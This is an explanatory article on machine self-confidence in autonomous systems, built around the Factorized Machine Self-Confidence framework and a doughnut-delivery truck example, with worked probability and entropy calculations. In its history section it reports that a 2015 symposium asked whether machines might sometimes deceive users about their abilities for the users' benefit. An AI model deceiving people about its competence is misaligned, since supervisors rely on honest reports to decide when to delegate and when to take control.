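# Self-confidence in autonomous systems: what it means, how to compute it and how to report it

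## What it means for a machine to report confidence in itself

A person who supervises an autonomous system, such as a delivery robot or an uncrewed aircraft, has to decide whether to give it a task, whether to watch it while it works, and when to cancel. Often that person cannot inspect the system. Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, describe aviation as heading this way: operators are moving from the cockpit to supervisory posts, the aircraft fly out of sight, and supervisors must interpret complex sensor readings and telemetry to make safe decisions. One remedy is for the system to estimate how well it is likely to do the job and report that estimate to the supervisor. Engineers call this machine self-confidence, meaning an autonomous system's own assessment of its ability to carry out an assigned task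 to a stated standard.

To launch a programme on this problem, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a wet night (*Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships*, 2019). The first car reports that in such conditions it tells people from objects with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99 percent accuracy on fewer than 100 attempts. DARPA leaves the choice to the rider, but by a rough calculation the second car looks better, provided that its attempts resembled tonight's drive. If each attempt counted as one judgement, 99 correct out of 100 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to a little over 5 percent, about half the first car's. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in knowing whether the past attempts resemble the task at hand.

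Most people who need such reports are not engineers. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, start from users who may know little about a machine's inner workings but must still judge when to use it and rely on it. Explaining those workings in full would defeat the purpose of handing over the job, so Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …*, treat autonomy as delegation. A manager who delegates wants to know whether the subordinate can do the work as intended, and cares much less about how each step is done.

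### Self-confidence, competence and trust

In its call for a 2015 symposium, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) similarly defined self-confidence as an agent's "perceived ability to effectively execute assigned tasks". AAAI said the assessment should include more than a probability of success calculated from the system's model of the task. It should also reflect how well the ability holds up under uncertainty about the world, the system's own state, and its reasoning and execution. Self-confidence differs from certainty, which is how narrowly a system's predictions cluster, because a system can be certain that it will fail.

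Machine self-confidence is a calculated quantity and implies no feeling, although its vocabulary comes from psychology. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) compares it with the output of a Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking something from noisy measurements. The filter produces an estimate, say of a vehicle's position, and a covariance matrix, which describes how far off the estimate is likely to be. When engineers have tuned the filter correctly, its errors against the true track have the spread that the matrix predicts. Machine self-confidence extends this idea from a single estimate to a whole task. This is harder because a task such as a delivery yields only one success or failure, while a tracking test yields an error at every time step.

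Suppose a robot completes 60 out of every 100 deliveries but reports a 90 percent chance of success before each one. Its competence, or how well it actually performs, is 60 percent, and its self-confidence is 90 percent. Software that lowered the reported figure to 60 percent would not make the robot better at deliveries, but it would spare the supervisor some bad decisions. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between perceived and actual competency in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*. Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), is the fullest attempt so far to compute self-confidence, and they acknowledge that a high score is not by itself evidence that the score is right.

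In their 2017 survey, Israelsen and Ahmed define trust as a psychological state in which the user willingly depends on another party after considering its characteristics, including its competence. Supervisors show trust or its absence when they assign a task, accept a plan, ask for a new one, or switch the autonomy off and take control. Users can rely on a system too much, which the literature calls misuse, or too little, which it calls disuse. A third failing, abuse, is the choice to deploy a system where it does not belong. The survey also cites a 2003 finding by Dzindolet and colleagues that feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not follow it. Evaluators should therefore judge a self-confidence signal first by what supervisors do with it, and only then by their questionnaire answers.

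Much of the research on automation uses "self-confidence" to mean the user's confidence in their own abilities. Williams, in *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, for instance, models how a human's trust and self-confidence change, so that a machine could adapt its behaviour to them. A dispatcher who doubts her ability to steer a truck by remote control may leave a robot that performs poorly in charge because she sees no alternative. The robot's report of its self-confidence does not include her doubt.

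### A truck, a pursuer and a dispatcher

Israelsen and colleagues explain their framework with a light-hearted example. A driverless truck must deliver doughnuts across a road network where a motorcycle gang will steal the cargo if it meets the truck. The truck can estimate the gang's position from roadside sensors. Before the run starts, a human dispatcher, who has no detailed knowledge of the truck or control over it, approves or cancels the delivery. A roundabout route may help the truck locate the gang but takes longer, while the quick route is riskier.

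The truck plans with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a task that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. A state describes everything the model tracks about the situation, which here is the positions of the truck and the gang. A small network with 13 intersections gives 13 × 13 = 169 states. In the simplest version, the sensors show where the gang is at every step. In each state the truck has up to five actions: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put.

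An action may not have its intended result, so the transition probabilities, P(s′ | s, a), give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. In several of Israelsen and colleagues' experiments, the truck reached the intended intersection with probability 0.7 and otherwise ended up at a different neighbouring one. A route of five moves therefore goes exactly as commanded only about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), without counting any interference from the gang. "Markov" refers to the simplifying assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the truck got there.

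Rewards express what the user wants as numbers. In one version of the example, the truck loses 100 points for every time step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it, and gains 1,000 on reaching the destination. A run that spends six steps on the road and then arrives earns 1,000 − 600 = 400 points. A run that ends in capture after three steps scores −1,300. The planner may also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a gain of 1,000 points ten steps away counts as about 599 now. The framework's designers point out that these figures are arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the truck's best behaviour unchanged, so a points total means little to a dispatcher until someone has decided what total is good enough.

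Because moves can misfire, a fixed route is of little use. The truck needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state it may find itself in. The algorithm that computes a policy from the model is the solver. One classic solver, value iteration, starts with a guess at how much each state is worth and improves the guess by applying this rule to every state:

V(s) ← the largest value, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

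The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action may lead to. After enough rounds of updating, the values stop changing, and the optimal policy is to take the best action in each state. This becomes difficult when there are many states. A network of 45 intersections has 2,025 states, and a second gang would raise that to 91,125. For large tasks, engineers use approximate solvers such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores only states reachable from the current one and returns a better policy the longer it runs.

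Once the truck has a policy, a program can test it in simulation. In each run, the program looks up the policy's action, draws the next state at random according to the transition probabilities, and repeats these steps until the truck arrives, the gang catches it or time runs out. It then records the total reward and starts again. The totals approximate the outcome distribution, which is the range of results the policy may produce and their probabilities. In one example, Israelsen and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs under an optimal policy. The totals fell into two clusters, and the truck reached its destination slightly less often than the gang caught it. Because the policy was already the best possible in the model, the weak result reflected the difficulty of the roads and starting positions, which a dispatcher would want to know about before approving the run.

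Ten thousand simulated runs give the success rate under the model to within about one percentage point, but the real rate may differ. If the model assumes the gang gives chase and the real gang now waits in ambush at the awkward junctions, another ten thousand runs will repeat the same mistake.

### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon used the term bounded rationality to describe how a reasoner with limited computing power, information and means of acting cannot be a perfect one. Israelsen and colleagues apply the idea to both the machine and its designers. Designers have to choose which variables the model contains, how long the solver may run, and which data to train on. Each choice is an assumption about the conditions the system will meet. The system should perform about as well as its designers intended when these assumptions hold, but its competence usually suffers, often drastically,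 when one fails.

The truck's designers considered how trucks and gangs normally behave on the roads. They may not have considered how odd weather affects the roadside sensors, or whether the onboard processor is powerful enough to find a safe route through a large network. It takes some thought to see which changes to the task matter. A truck that can deliver doughnuts can also deliver bread or medical supplies, because the cargo doesn't affect the driving problem. A late request to save fuel, avoid potholes or keep strictly to the speed limit does change the problem, and the old policy may handle it poorly.

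Some researchers have the system check its assumptions one by one. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated agent depends on a huge number of assumptions, that checking them might soon take more computing than the planning itself, and that nobody can list in advance every way an assumption might fail. A failed assumption also doesn't necessarily make the task fail. For example, the truck may get through because the gang's motorcycles break down. Israelsen and colleagues prefer to predict the outcomes that all the assumptions together lead to and compare these with what the user requires.

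The approach is more practical, but its proponents concede that the predictions come largely from the agent's own version of the task, so an error in that version can carry over into the self-confidence score. A builder who knows of one fragile assumption, such as a temperature limit on a sensor, would do well to check it directly in addition to computing any score.

### Agent, context and standard

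In the framework of Israelsen and colleagues, the agent is the software, meaning the algorithms, models and data that a system uses for its task, including every approximation in them. The context is everything outside the agent that affects the task, including the truck's hardware, the road network, the weather and the starting positions. An earlier assessment may therefore not apply when the same software runs on another truck, or on the same truck on a day hot enough to slow its processor.

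An outcome is any result that somebody cares about, such as the delivery time, the number of interceptions, the damaged doughnuts or the truck's courtesy to other road users. The evaluator is whoever judges the agent. This may be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, an engineer or a piece of software, and in self-assessment it is the agent itself. The evaluator judges the agent against a competency standard, which is a level of outcome or behaviour that a person has set, such as "arrive within ten steps without capture" or a minimum rate of successful deliveries over a month.

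How confident an agent should be depends on the standard it has to meet. Suppose that in simulation the truck arrives safely within ten steps on 70 percent of runs and within six steps on 40 percent. A dispatcher whose customer can wait ten steps should then receive a report of higher confidence than one whose customer can wait only six. A score without its standard is close to meaningless to a supervisor, because she cannot tell what it measures. A standard can cover how the agent works as well as what it achieves, for example by requiring the truck to keep four intersections between itself and the gang.

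A confidence report can be general ("handles city streets in hot weather") or tied to particular conditions. Israelsen and colleagues give an example of the second kind: a truck can evade a gang over a range of 80 km with 200 kg of doughnuts, at no more than 50 km/h, when the roadside sensors are between 0 and 30 °C. Specific reports like this are much easier to check than general ones.

An evaluator can make the assessment before, during or after the task, to inform different decisions. Before the task, the dispatcher decides whether to approve it. During the task, news of a closed road may require a new estimate, and the agent can now compare real events with the ones it predicted. Afterwards, an engineer may want to know whether the truck needs better software or hardware. FaMSeC focuses on the assessment before the task, when calling off the task wastes the least.

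A good estimate at the start does not guarantee good ones later. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical settings, therefore covers all three stages. Partway through its task, an agent may be highly confident that no setback has occurred when one has, and still finish, so checking only the final result would not reveal the error.

### Where the idea came from

An early version came out of space robotics. Around 2010 Roehr and Shi, in *Using a self-confidence measure for a system-initiated switch between autonomy modes*, considered a team of lunar robots with human operators on the ground. They wanted each robot to ask for help at the right moments, so that no operator had to watch it constantly. Their rule compares two numbers between 0 and 1. The operator's trust, τ, comes from the robot's record of success on the task at a given level of autonomy, and stays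 fixed during a run. The robot's self-confidence, κ, is its running estimate that it will succeed, from past experience, its own condition and the state of the task. The robot may act alone only while

κ > 1 − τ

A robot with a trust value of 0.8 can carry on until its self-confidence falls to 0.2, whereas one with a trust value of 0.3 has to call the operator as soon as its self-confidence drops to 0.7. This simple rule keeps the machine's estimate separate from the human's trust, as later work also did. Roehr and Shi tested it only in simulation, where random events lowered the robot's self-confidence and a simulated operator stepped in, failing in one case out of ten. They left the details of computing self-confidence on a real robot to later work, so their experiment shows how control switches to the operator but gives no evidence that a robot's self-confidence can predict its success.

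How to compute a machine's self-confidence became a research question in its own right at the AAAI symposium on self-confidence in autonomous systems, held in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2015. A key goal was to establish formal, computable definitions, according to Ahmed, Bello and colleagues (2016) in *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports*. Participants discussed whether a system can know what it is able to do, whether it has enough information to act, and how it should express the result. They also asked whether a machine should always report honestly, or whether deceiving users about its abilities might sometimes benefit them.

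In the same year, Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" for a display with indicator values that human experts set by hand. Matthew Aitken's 2016 thesis, and a workshop paper he wrote with four colleagues, replaced the single judgement with five factors that a planning system could in principle score for itself. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, then developed a method for scoring one of the five, solver quality, and tested it on a simulated vehicle.

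DARPA's programme, Competency-Aware Machine Learning, followed in January 2019 and extended the question to systems that learn. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, which now lists the programme as complete, learning systems could perform well in conditions like those of their training but could not communicate how likely they were to succeed in others. The programme was meant to fill that gap. The full account of FaMSeC, in a journal version dated August 2025, gives working methods for two of the five factors, the likely outcomes and the quality of the solver. For the other three, which concern the model, the user's intent and past experience, it offers definitions and some promising leads.

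## How self-confidence differs from certainty

A system's self-confidence depends on whether the result it predicts meets the user's standard, while its certainty depends only on how narrowly its predictions cluster. If the gang catches the doughnut truck in nearly every simulated run, the truck's software can be very certain of the outcome, but its self-confidence should be close to zero.

A common measure of certainty is entropy, the average amount of information, in bits, that a person gains on learning the result. The less there is to learn, the more certain the prediction was. For a task that succeeds with probability p and otherwise fails, the formula is

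H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no result is highest, at one bit, when the probability of success, p, is 0.5. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 both give about 0.14 bits, because swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. A dispatcher who saw only the entropy could not tell a truck that almost always delivers its cargo from one that almost always loses it. The variance, p(1 − p), has the same problem, since it is 0.0196 for both trucks.

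When results come in degrees, a system can also be very uncertain and still deserve full confidence. Suppose that the gang is away, that four trucks must each arrive within ten steps, and that simulation gives these arrival times:

| Truck | Arrival time | Entropy of the arrival time | Chance of arriving within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 6 steps | 0 bits | 100% |
| B | Always 14 steps | 0 bits | 0% |
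| C | 3 to 10 steps, all equally likely | 3 bits | 100% |
| D | 7 to 14 steps, all equally likely | 3 bits | 50% |

Truck C always arrives in time, although nobody can predict exactly when, while truck B is perfectly predictable and always late. If the customer agrees to wait fourteen steps, the chances of arriving in time rise to 100 percent for both B and D, but none of the entropies change. A designer could instead compute the entropy of whether the truck meets the standard. That gives zero for truck C, which seems right, but it also gives zero for truck B, which never meets the original standard.

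One remedy is to report self-confidence on a scale from −1, a complete lack of confidence, to +1, complete confidence, with zero meaning "total uncertainty". Israelsen and Ahmed attribute this suggestion to Matthew Aitken, whose thesis introduced the five factors. For example, if p is the probability of success, the rule 2p − 1 converts 0.02 to −0.96 and 0.98 to +0.96. The sign shows which result the system expects, and the distance from zero shows how certain it is. However, a truck with good evidence that its chance of success is even gets the same score, zero, as a truck with no evidence either way.

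### How the early papers worded it

The organisers of the 2015 symposium wanted an assessment of robustness as well as a probability of success, and in AAAI's call they limited the assessment to "a defined region of autonomous behavior". According to Ahmed and colleagues, participants discussed the limits of certainty in machine reasoning at length, but treated them as one influence on good decisions and on whether users accept the machine.

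The contributed papers, listed in AAAI's *Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, include work on robots that pick parts from bins, language understanding and adaptive flight control. According to Ahmed and colleagues, most authors approached confidence by studying statistical ways to judge whether the available information was adequate, while others studied how well a plan survives setbacks.

*An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) measures how unusual a set of observations is under the system's own probabilistic model. Very unusual observations mean either that something rare has happened or that the model doesn't fit the case, in which case its predictions are unreliable. This is confidence in the model rather than in the task, since the gang may behave exactly as the truck's model expects and still catch the truck.

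By 2018, Israelsen and colleagues were defining self-confidence as a perceived ability to achieve goals "after accounting for" the kinds of uncertainty that the organisers had listed. On a weaker reading, a single probability that averages over all those uncertainties could meet this definition. But such a probability doesn't assess robustness, because averaging hides how far the answer would move if an assumption changed. The same paper also describes self-confidence as "self-trust" and says it should show how well the system's processes suit the task, so Israelsen and colleagues evidently meant the stronger reading, in which self-confidence includes an assessment of robustness.

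### When one component is certain

Many systems already produce a number labelled "confidence". Image classifiers, for instance, usually attach one to each label. Suppose the truck's classifier labels the structure ahead as the east bridge with 99 percent confidence. If the plan sends the truck across that bridge, where the gang catches it seven times in ten, the delivery will probably fail even though the label is almost certainly right. Conversely, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a bread van from a milk van in front, but this doesn't affect the delivery if the truck would overtake either in the same way.

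Turning the certainty of components into confidence in a mission requires an account of how the mission depends on them. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose one for an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline on the sea floor. The vehicle must follow the pipe and steer round obstacles without losing track of the pipe. Before the mission, engineers prove mathematically that it will do this if certain assumptions hold. During the mission, software estimates the probability that each assumption holds and combines the estimates.

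Which assumptions count depends on the situation. The vehicle must always be in a state that the proof covers, respond to commands as the model predicts, and measure the pipeline to within a known error. If the sonar shows no obstacle, it must also be true that the detector has not missed one. If it shows an obstacle, the obstacle must be real and the measured distance about right. (The formula that Ruchkin and colleagues print swaps the missed obstacle and the false alarm between the two situations, so a builder should follow their explanation instead.)

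When an obstacle is in view, five assumptions must all hold. If each has a probability of 0.9 and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. They are unlikely to be independent, since one blurred sonar image can invalidate several at once. An engineer who doesn't know how they are related can say only that the joint probability is between 0.5 and 0.9.

Ruchkin and colleagues treat the combined figure as a lower bound on the probability that the mission is safe, not as the probability itself, because a mission can stay safe even if an assumption fails. For example, a strong current may break an assumption when there is nothing to hit. The bound is valid only if the engineers have identified every assumption that matters. Ruchkin and colleagues were still building the system when they wrote.

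Cao (2023) presents a method for predicting a robot's success at a task. The robot tracks how well its assumptions match its hardware and surroundings, and uses past experience to estimate how that match will affect its success. The predictions were accurate in two simulated navigation tasks and for a real robot that arranged coloured blocks on a table.

FaMSeC has the opposite gap because it concentrates on decision-making and takes perception for granted, as Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge. A truck could have an excellent plan and a high score for it while a faulty sensor reports the gang on the wrong road, so a builder needs to assess both perception and decision-making.

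### Uncertainty about the probability itself

Suppose two delivery robots each estimate a 0.8 chance of success. Their engineers are unsure of some numbers in the models, such as how often a turn misfires or how fast the gang rides, so they rerun the simulation across the range of values they consider plausible. The first robot's estimate stays between 0.78 and 0.82, while the second's varies from 0.3 to 0.95.

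First-order uncertainty is the chance of failure that remains even if the model is exactly right. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about that chance. *Estimate Stability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates second-order uncertainty with events that a person might consider 50 percent likely, including a fair coin landing heads and a friend coming to a party. New information could easily change the estimate for the friend, but the person expects to learn nothing before the toss that would change the estimate for the coin.

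Suppose that the second robot's true success rate is either 0.95 or 0.3, depending on how the gang behaves this month. For the average to be 0.8, the good case must have a probability of 10/13, or about 77 percent. The expected number of successes in ten deliveries is then eight for each robot. The chance of five or fewer is about 3 percent for the first robot, if its rate is 0.8, and about 22 percent for the second, because most of its deliveries fail in a bad month.

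Second-order uncertainty also affects what the dispatcher should do before a single run. Suppose a success earns 100 points and a failure loses 200, so a delivery is worth attempting when its probability of success is above two thirds. At 0.8, either robot's run is worth 40 points on average. If the dispatcher could find out how the gang is behaving before she decides, she would still send the first robot, because its probability of success is 0.78 even in a bad month. She would cancel the second robot's run in a bad month, which would raise its average to about 65 points. A scouting report on the second robot's roads is therefore worth about 25 points to her, while one on the first's is worth nothing.

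A stable estimate can indicate low confidence. If a truck's chance of success stays between 0.01 and 0.03 under every plausible change, the estimate is very stable, but the truck should not set out. The dispatcher can use the range to judge how far to rely on the estimate, and the estimate to judge whether the task is likely to go well.

### Adding sensitivity and robustness to the estimate

In 2016 Sweet and colleagues proposed that a planning agent should assess itself in layers, covering both the probability of success and the uncertainty about that probability. Israelsen and colleagues summarise the result as a combination of how likely the task is to succeed and how sensitive that likelihood is to uncertain data. The two robots above would have the same likelihood of success but very different sensitivities.

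Kuter and Miller (2015), in *Computational Mechanisms to Support Reporting of Self Confidence of Automated/Autonomous Systems*, assessed how fragile a plan is. Their method, as Israelsen and colleagues describe it, applies to planners that break a large task into smaller ones. For the truck, "deliver the doughnuts" might become "load", "drive to the bridge", "cross" and "unload". A technique called counter-planning then searches for events that would defeat the plan, such as a closed bridge or a gang at the junction before it. For each event, a repair algorithm tries to fix the plan, perhaps by sending the truck to another bridge. An agent has more confidence in a plan that can cope with more of these events.

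Repair is a sensible test of a plan because replacing part of a plan is often quicker than starting again. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) cites a 2006 result by Fox and colleagues for this. In the repair literature, "stability" means how closely the new plan resembles the old one, whereas Israelsen and colleagues use "plan stability" to mean how well a plan withstands threats, which is what Kuter and Miller evaluate. A truck that can always find a completely different route is robust, but its repaired plans are not stable in the repair literature's sense.

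Counting the threats that a plan survives would not be enough, because some threats are much more common than others. A plan that can handle nine threats out of ten still succeeds at most half the time if the tenth is an ambush that happens on half of all runs. Another plan may be unable to handle five threats, but if each happens once in a thousand runs, they cause it to fail on at most about one run in 200. So the assessment has to include the probability of success as well as robustness.

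The method also relies on a fixed store of knowledge about the task and its setting, so Israelsen and colleagues consider it suitable only for well-understood environments. If the store has no entry for flooding, counter-planning will never produce a flooded road. Neither proposal includes explicit competency standards, which FaMSeC later added.

### Is it only the probability of success?

A sceptic could still argue that self-confidence is just the probability of success. Once the user has set a standard, each run either meets it or doesn't, and a well-designed system can average over all its uncertainty, including uncertainty about its own model, to get one probability of meeting it. For a single delivery with fixed stakes and no chance to investigate first, the dispatcher needs only that number, and she should treat the two robots at 0.8 the same. Some researchers take a similar approach.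 Guyer and Dietterich, for example, developed a method that estimates the probability that an agent's total reward will fall within a range the user has chosen.

Israelsen and colleagues reply that a system can have a high probability of success but be likely to succeed only barely. They borrow the idea from engineering, where confidence in a design rises with the safety margin and falls with the uncertainty. Suppose the truck has ten steps to make a delivery. On one route it arrives in exactly ten steps on 95 runs out of 100, and on another it arrives in six steps equally often. Both routes have a success probability of 0.95. If unexpected roadworks add one step, the first route's probability falls to zero, while the second's hardly changes.

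Designers cannot list every delay in advance, and the margin gives some protection against the ones they left out. The sceptic can answer that the roadworks belonged in the model, and that including them would have made the two probabilities differ from the start. This is correct in principle, and the margin would add nothing if the model were complete and the standard captured everything the customer cared about. The formula in "Scoring the likely outcomes against the user's standard" is for deciding how much margin is worth having.

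A single probability also doesn't show why the system is uncertain. A truck may report 0.8 because the roads are dangerous, because its solver had too little time, or because nobody has measured the gang's habits. The dispatcher might postpone the run in the first case, give the solver more time in the second, and send out a scout in the third. The number also doesn't show how precise the estimate is. Sixteen successes in 20 simulated runs and 8,000 in 10,000 both give 0.8, but with the smaller sample, the success rate under the model could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent.

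These replies justify giving the supervisor more information than a probability, but they give much less reason to replace the probability with some other single score. A score that blended the margin, the cause of the doubt and the quality of the estimate would again hide all three. It would also be harder to check. An evaluator can test the calibration of a stated probability of 0.8 by comparing it with the share of such tasks that succeed, but a blended score of 0.8 is not a prediction of that share. It is safer to report the probability of meeting the standard as a separate figure, with the margin and the plausible range next to it.

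The range is also somewhat suspect, because it covers only the changes somebody thought to try. Israelsen and colleagues concede that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for.

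## The factors that make up self-confidence and how they combine

The display that Hutchins and colleagues described in 2015 used values set by hand by experts to warn users, during the task, of gaps in the system's decision-making or perception. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to foresee each situation and choose values for it. Even on the doughnut truck's small network of 13 intersections, the truck, the gang and the destination can be placed at different intersections in 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716 ways, without considering the weather or a second town.

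FaMSeC replaces the hand-set values with calculations. As Israelsen and Ahmed explain, the system scores itself from information it already has after setting up and solving the task, so no expert has to assign a value to each of the 1,716 deliveries. Experts still design the scoring formulas, and a person still sets the competency standards. Ideally, each score matches what an expert designer would conclude after examining the same part of the system.

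The framework produces several scores because a single score doesn't show why confidence is low or what to do about it. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in software agents built from language models. If an agent receives an incomplete request and reports a single low confidence score, the user cannot tell whether the request was unclear or the task was clear but hard. If the agent picks an interpretation arbitrarily and reports high confidence, it may do the wrong job without anyone noticing. With a separate score for uncertainty about the request, the agent can show that it needs an answer from the user.

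### The five factors

Israelsen and colleagues link the factors to the stages of the system's decision-making. The system turns a request into a formal task, a solver computes a policy from the model of that task, and the policy leads to outcomes, which the system can record for later use. Factor names vary between papers. For example, *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) calls intent alignment "command interpretation" and past experience "past performance".

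Intent alignment is whether the system understood what the user wanted and translated it into the right task. Suppose the dispatcher asks for a quick but careful delivery, and software converts her request into rewards. The truck gains 1,000 points on arrival and loses 100 for each step. It can take a six-step route with a 20 percent chance of capture or a ten-step route with a 5 percent chance, and for simplicity any capture happens at the last step. If the penalty for capture is 1,000 points, the quick route averages 0 points and the slow one −100, so the planner chooses the quick route. If the software interprets "careful" as a penalty of 5,000, the averages become −800 and −300, and the planner chooses the slow route. The simulations use whichever penalty the software picked, so their results cannot show whether it matches what the dispatcher meant.

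Model validity is whether the model represents the real world well enough. The system can judge this by comparing the model's predictions with what it observes. The truck's model gives each move a 0.7 probability of reaching the intended intersection. If wet roads reduce the actual probability to 0.5, a three-move route goes exactly as commanded about 13 percent of the time, while the model predicts 34 percent.

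Solver quality describes how well the solver's approximations suit the task and the model, assuming the model is correct. A tree search that looks only a few moves ahead may work on a small road network but do badly on a large one. In systems that learn, poor training data can affect solver quality if the system uses it to learn a policy, or model validity if the system uses it to learn its model.

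Outcome assessment measures whether the likely results are acceptable to the user. An autonomous truck may interpret the request correctly, have an accurate model and find the best possible policy, yet still be unlikely to succeed because the roads are dangerous. In 2018 Israelsen and colleagues compared solver quality to an athlete's ability, and outcome assessment to the athlete's view of how the game will end. Even a very able athlete may know that the team is too far behind to win. A weak and naive athlete may misjudge the game, so their prediction deserves little trust.

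Past experience covers what the system can learn from its own record and from the records of other systems that have done similar work. Unlike model validity and solver quality, it measures how well the model and the policy worked together when the system used them. If three trucks from another bakery lost their cargo at the same bridge this week, the truck's score for past experience should fall, even though its model and solver have not changed.

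### Five test scenarios

Israelsen and colleagues describe five changes to the delivery task and whether the most relevant scores should rise or fall with each.

| Change to the delivery | Expected effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| The truck attempts the task for the first time, and its rewards match the dispatcher's preferences exactly | Intent alignment higher, past experience lower |
| The dispatcher's input leaves the rewards uncertain, and the truck did badly on the same roads before | Intent alignment lower, past experience lower |
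| The model divides time and space more finely (or more coarsely) | Model validity higher (or lower) |
| The tree search uses more samples (or fewer) | Solver quality higher (or lower) |
| The truck must pass through an extra location on its way, and that location moves further from the destination or the time limit tightens | Outcome assessment lower |

The scenarios are hypothetical, so they describe how the scores should work but are not evidence that the scores work that way. A builder can turn them into tests, for instance by cutting the solver's samples by 90 percent and checking that the solver quality score falls.

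The 2018 version of the table used a scale from −1 to +1. A truck with no past experience scored 0 on that factor, and a truck with bad experience scored below 0. The newer table lists both as "lower". The distinction is worth keeping, because a dispatcher might reasonably send a truck down a road it has never tried but not down one where it keeps losing its cargo.

Some of the changes affect more than one score. Suppose the small network has 20 roads between its 13 intersections, and an engineer adds a halfway point to each road. The truck and the gang can now each be in 33 places, so the number of states rises from 169 to 1,089. Unless the solver gets more computing time, it will search this larger space less thoroughly, and solver quality may fall as model validity rises. Giving a tree search more samples may produce a better policy, which would improve the likely outcomes as well as the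 solver's score.

The third scenario also assumes that the extra detail is accurate. With 1,089 states, the engineer must estimate many more transition probabilities from the same records. If those estimates are poor, the finer model may predict worse than the coarse one. Scoring a model by how well it predicts is therefore safer than scoring it by its resolution.

### What the system achieves and how

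Israelsen and colleagues think a self-assessment should cover both what the system achieves and how it achieves it. Outcome assessment covers what the system achieves. This includes visible behaviour, such as the truck's distance from the gang, because the evaluator can check it in the simulated runs just like an arrival time. The other four factors cover how the system gets its results, and concern the components behind the prediction, which a dispatcher would not normally see.

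Suppose two trucks both predict that they will succeed on 90 percent of runs. Engineers have checked the first truck's model against 500 real deliveries, but they copied the second truck's model from another city. The trucks would have the same outcome score, and only the scores for model validity and past experience would give the dispatcher a reason to prefer the first.

The division is not strict. An engineer can also use solver quality to study what results a given solver can achieve. Past experience is also hard to classify, since a record of real deliveries is evidence about results as much as about methods.

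Israelsen and colleagues accept that other researchers could add to the five factors, and that some factors will not apply to every task. For example, value iteration can find an exact optimal policy for the 169-state network, so a separate score for solver quality would add nothing. If the truck has to learn some transition probabilities as it drives, an engineer might merge solver quality with model validity.

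Work on language-model agents divides uncertainty differently. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), the agent separates uncertainty about the user's goal from the uncertainty that would remain once the goal was clear. It then asks the user, looks for evidence about the world, or goes ahead. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) distinguishes three sources of uncertainty for agents that write software: ambiguity in the task, variation between repeated attempts, and uncertainty in the model that forecasts success. Large variation between attempts is a reason to run the agent several times and combine the results, whereas an uncertain forecast is a reason to decline the task or pass it to a person.

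Dividing self-confidence into factors is more useful when the factors lead to different actions. An engineer who can rewrite the rewards, collect more data or replace the solver will get more use out of five separate scores than a dispatcher who can only approve or cancel a delivery.

### When the outcome score misleads

Israelsen and colleagues simulated the truck on an easy road map, with several escape routes and several ways to reach the destination. The standard was a total reward of at least zero, which, given their reward values, meant arriving within ten steps without being captured. With an optimal policy, the truck had good prospects. They also simulated, on the same map, a policy from a solver that had stopped before it fully converged. Every run with that policy ended with a negative total, and the outcome score fell to its minimum of −1.

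This can happen with value iteration, for example. If the solver starts by valuing every state at zero, each round of updates spreads the effect of the destination's reward one move further. After three rounds, the policy for a truck eight moves away doesn't take the destination into account. The truck may avoid a nearby gang, but otherwise it wanders and loses 100 points at every step.

The outcome score of −1 is a correct prediction, because the truck would fail with this policy. However, a truck with the best possible policy also scores −1 on a map where it cannot get past the gang. The dispatcher should cancel the run on the impossible map, but on the easy map she should let the solver run longer and then ask for a new assessment. She can tell the two cases apart with the solver score, which compares the policy's simulated results with those of a more thorough solver on the same task.

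The outcome score depends on the solver score, but not the other way around. If the solver is poor, the outcome score is an unreliable measure of the task's difficulty. But a poor outcome score gives no reason to doubt the solver score, since a good solver may be working on a map where no route is likely to succeed. Both scores also depend on model validity, because the truck uses the model to plan and to simulate. All three depend on intent alignment, because an excellent plan for the wrong task doesn't help the dispatcher.

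When one of these earlier factors has a low score, the later scores may be too high or too low. If the gang is slower than it is in the model, the truck's outcome score would be too low, and if the gang is faster, the score would be too high. An engineer investigating a low outcome score should therefore check the request first, then the model, and then the solver.

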